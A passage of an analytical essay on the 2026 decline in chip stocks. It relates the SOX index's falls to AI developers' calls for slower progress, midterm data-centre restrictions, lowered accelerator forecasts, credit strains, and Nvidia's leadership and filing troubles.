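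In 2026, chip stocks never became as expensive as Cisco's shares had been. At its June peak, the SOX traded at 28 times forecast earnings, a fifth of Cisco's multiple. For chip stocks to fall as far as Cisco's shares did, chipmakers' profits would have to collapse too.

### The sell-offs of 2026

The SOX closed at a record 14,635 on 22 June. Chip shares fell sharply worldwide the next day, and analysts quoted in ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026) suggested profit-taking, a likely rise in interest rates and doubts about the return on AI spending as causes. The index lost 20.6 per cent in July and recovered most of its losses by early October. It then fell 15.4 per cent in October and 11.7 per cent in November, a combined loss of just over a quarter. These were its first consecutive monthly falls of more than 10 per cent since 2008, according to *Chip Stocks Just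 Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower AI development | Micron −6%, SK Hynix −7% in early trading |
| 30 October | Intel forecasts weak sales | Intel −29%, SOX −7.2% |
| 4 November | Democrats have won both houses of Congress | SOX −3.1%, Microsoft +6.7% |
| 5 November | No major company news | SOX −12.25%, Nvidia −9.3% |
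| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | Nvidia down 12 to 14% at the open, about 4% by midday |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports that revenue has doubled | Nvidia's shares keep falling over the following days |
| 20 and 24 November | | SOX −10.7% and −7.9% |
| 4 December | Nvidia misses a filing deadline, and a report says OpenAI's revenue is flat | SOX −6.4%, Nvidia −7.8% |

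By the close on 4 December the index was 36 per cent below its June record, near the 40 per cent fall that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. The fall looks smaller when measured from the October close.

Forecast profits rose throughout the first part of this decline. MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026) reports that the SOX's forward multiple fell from 28 in June to 16 on 30 October. The index fell 27 per cent between those dates, so forecast profits must have risen by about 28 per cent. Part of that increase is automatic, because profits are expected to grow and a twelve-month forecast made in October ends four months later than one made in June.

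In the formula for a mature firm, a drop in the multiple from 28 to 16 means the gap between the discount rate and long-run growth widened by about 2.5 percentage points. Unless investors were selling in a panic, they must have required a higher return, expected less growth after the forecast year, or both.

### A call for slower development

Chip stocks fell on 14 September after news that concerned only demand. The Saturday before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed but added that this did not mean stopping. *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) reported that on Monday morning Micron and Sandisk fell 6 per cent, SK Hynix's US-listed shares fell 7 per cent, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 fell 2 per cent. CBS News' *Tech stocks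 slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq lost 147 points, well under 1 per cent.

The Jevons paradox, which optimists usually cite in response to news like DeepSeek's and TurboQuant's, doesn't apply here because nobody had found a way to do the same work with fewer chips. If developers train less, they buy fewer chips, and the only open questions are whether they will train less and by how much.

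Suppose, using invented numbers, that training takes a third of all AI hardware. A permanent cut of one-fifth in training would then lower hardware sales by 6.7 per cent, about as much as the shares fell, but this matches the fall only if investors were certain of the cut. If they gave it one chance in four, training would have to shrink by four-fifths to justify the same fall. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had changed its spending plans. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed out that the essay did not recommend lower capital expenditure, though many investors had begun to wonder what would happen if training slowed.

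Memory makers are also an odd group to lead such a fall, because accelerators do the calculation in training and Sandisk's flash memory matters much less. As in March, the shares that fell most had already made very large gains, with Sandisk up 735 per cent for the year by late June.

### What the election changed

The midterm elections gave investors a more concrete reason to expect fewer data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and supported restrictions in all but one (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, expected Texas to supply 25 to 30 per cent of data-centre capacity.

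The table gives closing prices, except that the 5 November figures for Microsoft, Amazon, IREN and Applied Digital are from that afternoon. IREN and Applied Digital run data centres.

| | 4 November | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −2% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.5% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% |
| SOX | −3.1% | −12.25% |
| AMD | +1% | −17% |
| Applied Digital | −6.7% | −14% or more |
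| IREN | −11% | −14% or more |

On 4 November investors treated companies that pay for data centres differently from companies that earn money by building or running them. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) lists four smaller data-centre operators, whose shares fell by an average of almost 13 per cent. According to analysts in Reuters' *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally* (2026), hyperscalers gained because slower building would relieve their strained cash flow and because their existing data centres would be worth more if rivals could not add new ones.

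Of these explanations, only lower expected spending predicts this split. A general flight from risk would have pushed down the S&P 500, which rose. Higher bond yields would have hurt all these companies, but yields on long-dated government bonds fell that day. AMD's small rise is a weak counterexample, because the company had just forecast faster growth for 2027 than analysts expected.

The rise in hyperscalers' share prices was also a bad sign for chip makers. If shareholders in Amazon and Microsoft welcome the news that their companies may have to build less, they probably think the last few data centres planned are not worth their cost. Managers may then cut chip orders even where no law requires them to.

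The fall on 5 November is harder to explain. The election result had been public for a full day of trading, which is why *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) describes the selling as delayed. No company had made an announcement that could explain a drop of that size, and no hyperscaler had reduced its plans (Ehsan, 2026, *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*). The new information in between was mostly interpretation of the result. Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, told a conference that building in the United States would be harder. Ives moved his forecast for the peak in technology companies' spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses put at risk about 30 per cent of the US capacity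 expected in 2028.

These estimates cover the relevant years and are large enough to affect share prices. The SOX lost 15 per cent over the two days. A delay of a little under two years in every payment to shareholders would justify that fall at a discount rate of 9 per cent. The UBS figure justifies a smaller one. If the United States has 60 per cent of the world's new capacity, and investors expect half of the US capacity at risk never to be built, chip makers would lose 9 per cent of their 2028 sales. That would justify a 9 per cent fall in their shares only if sales stayed that much lower in every later year. Powell McCormick also said that every hyperscaler was considering building abroad, and Nvidia earns the same profit on a chip sold for a data centre in another country.

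Power companies fell less than a slowdown in data-centre construction would suggest. On the afternoon of 5 November, GE Vernova was down about 6 per cent and Constellation 3 per cent, whereas both had fallen about 21 per cent after the DeepSeek news. That news concerned computing and affected power stations only indirectly, while the election directly threatened the data centres that need the power. One of the reactions was probably out of proportion, but the comparison does not show which.

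### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In mid-November SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of world spending on AI accelerators by about 28 per cent for 2028 and about 40 per cent for 2030. It cited weaker demand, tighter financing and scrutiny by regulators, according to International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026). If a chip maker's profits fell in line with these cuts, with 2027 unchanged and the 40 per cent reduction continuing after 2030, its value would fall by a little under 40 per cent, slightly more than the SOX fell from June to early December.

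The match between the fall in price and the cut in forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors may never have believed the earlier, higher forecast. But the June price was 28 times forecast earnings, which made sense only if earnings grew rapidly for years. The cuts came one day before Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled. The lower forecasts and the reported revenue can both be accurate because they cover different years.

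News from the top of the supply chain has since supported the pessimists. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Ehsan notes that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below the company's target. OpenAI brings in about a fifth of the AI sales that Damodaran estimated for November, so a long pause in its growth would affect every supplier.

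### Borrowed money and bond yields

Many buyers of accelerators need outside money to pay for them. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, each lost at least half of their market value between 6 October and 5 November. On 5 November, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Larger customers, including Amazon, Meta and Google, had also begun to spend more cash than they took in. *Amazon, Microsoft and other tech giants close higher after Democrats’ midterm sweep* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of new shares and Oracle to issue $20 billion of shares and bonds.

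About $47.5 billion of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue came from customers other than hyperscalers. In a hypothetical case where lenders stopped financing a quarter of those purchases, Nvidia would lose about 10 per cent of its total revenue. Credit problems at small companies could therefore justify a noticeable fall in Nvidia's share price. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, who described the "crisis of confidence" on 2 November, listed funding among investors' worries, but he disagreed with the pessimists because every large cloud company had kept or raised its spending plans for the year.

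Bond yields explain much less. The ten-year US government yield fell from 5.29 per cent in September to as low as 4.80 per cent in early November, after a month in which the SOX lost 15 per cent. It climbed back to 5.15 per cent by 13 November. With a gap of five points between the discount rate and the growth rate, a 0.35-point rise in the discount rate lowers a mature firm's value by 6 to 7 per cent, so higher yields may have added to that week's losses. They cannot account for a 2.5-point widening of that gap between June and October. Their main effect was probably indirect, through the interest that CoreWeave and similar companies pay.

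### Trouble at Intel and Nvidia

Intel's forecast disappointed investors mainly because the company expected sales of its PC chips to fall by more than 20 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* describes how the selling spread to other chip makers. Even if Intel made up a tenth of the SOX, the 29 per cent fall in its shares would account for less than three points of the index's 7.2 per cent fall that day. The forecast was poor evidence about AI demand, because Intel's data-centre business had done well and Rasgon blamed the weak PC sales on high memory prices, which AI demand had caused.

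Nvidia's trouble was more serious. Mills (2026), in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, and Revell (2026), in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*, reported Huang's departure on 12 November. The shares recovered most of their opening loss by noon that day, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). On 4 December the company told regulators that its quarterly report would be late (ABC News, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report*, 2026). It cited a board investigation and a material weakness in its internal controls, which arose partly because senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy requires. Nvidia had not missed such a deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), and expected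 to file by 9 December.

Nvidia's shares lost 25 per cent in November. In log terms, about two-fifths of that loss came by the close on 5 November, a week before Huang resigned. A little over a third came between then and 13 November, and the rest came in the second half of the month, after the results. The resignation can therefore explain at most the loss between 5 and 13 November, plus any later losses caused by doubts it raised about the company's management.

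Other companies' shares help to separate the causes. Broadcom, which helps hyperscalers design rival chips, lost only 0.55 per cent in November, which suggests that much of Nvidia's loss was specific to Nvidia. But Marvell, which does similar work, lost 26 per cent, so the evidence is mixed. On 4 December, by contrast, AMD fell 8.0 per cent and Broadcom 7.8 per cent, the same as Nvidia. A late filing at Nvidia gives investors no reason to sell its competitors' shares, so the report about OpenAI better explains that day's falls.

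### Forced selling

Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors called the 5 November selloff "a true panic" in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Investors traded a record of about $80 billion of the largest fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, and it closed at its low for the day. The VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares, rose 70 per cent.

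Forced selling by leveraged funds cannot have been the main cause of the fall, because these funds trade near the close. The SOX had already been down as much as 11.2 per cent by shortly after two in the afternoon in New York, and it closed down 12.25 per cent, so the funds can have added only about one point. Investors who had borrowed to buy chip shares may have sold earlier in the day, but there are no published figures on how many did. If their selling had caused most of the fall, prices should have recovered quickly once it stopped. The Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.1 per cent on Friday 6 November, after losing 5.5 per cent.

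### AMD in two weeks

AMD's shares fell 28.6 per cent and then rose 44.7 per cent within two weeks, ending about 3 per cent above where they began. For both moves to be right, investors must have learned something that justified cutting their estimate of AMD's value by more than a quarter and then, within days, something else that justified raising it by almost half.

The election could justify part of the fall, but not a recovery, because its result did not change. The most plausible good news is Nvidia's crisis. International Business Times reports that some rival chip makers gained at first, as investors bet that they would take market share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accelerators make up half of AMD's value and that it has 8 per cent of the accelerator market. A rise of 44.7 per cent would then be justified if AMD's market share were going to rise to about 15 per cent.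 If those seven points all came from Nvidia, it would lose roughly a tenth of its accelerator sales, which is about the same proportion as the fall in its share price between 5 and 13 November.

The figures can therefore be reconciled, but nothing about either company's chips changed when Huang left, and customers who have written software for Nvidia's accelerators cannot switch in a week. Investors soon reconsidered, and AMD fell roughly 9 per cent on 13 November and about 4 per cent more in early trading the following Monday. At least one of the two big moves was too large, and probably both were.

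The SOX index as a whole swung in a similar way. Its falls on 5, 20 and 24 November alone would have cut it by 28 per cent, but it lost 11.7 per cent that month, so it gained about 22 per cent over the other 17 trading days. Some of this is reasonable, because when AI's future is very uncertain, small pieces of news can greatly change expectations for the 2030s. But the election result was public by 4 November and Huang's resignation concerned one company, which leaves little news to justify a gain that large.
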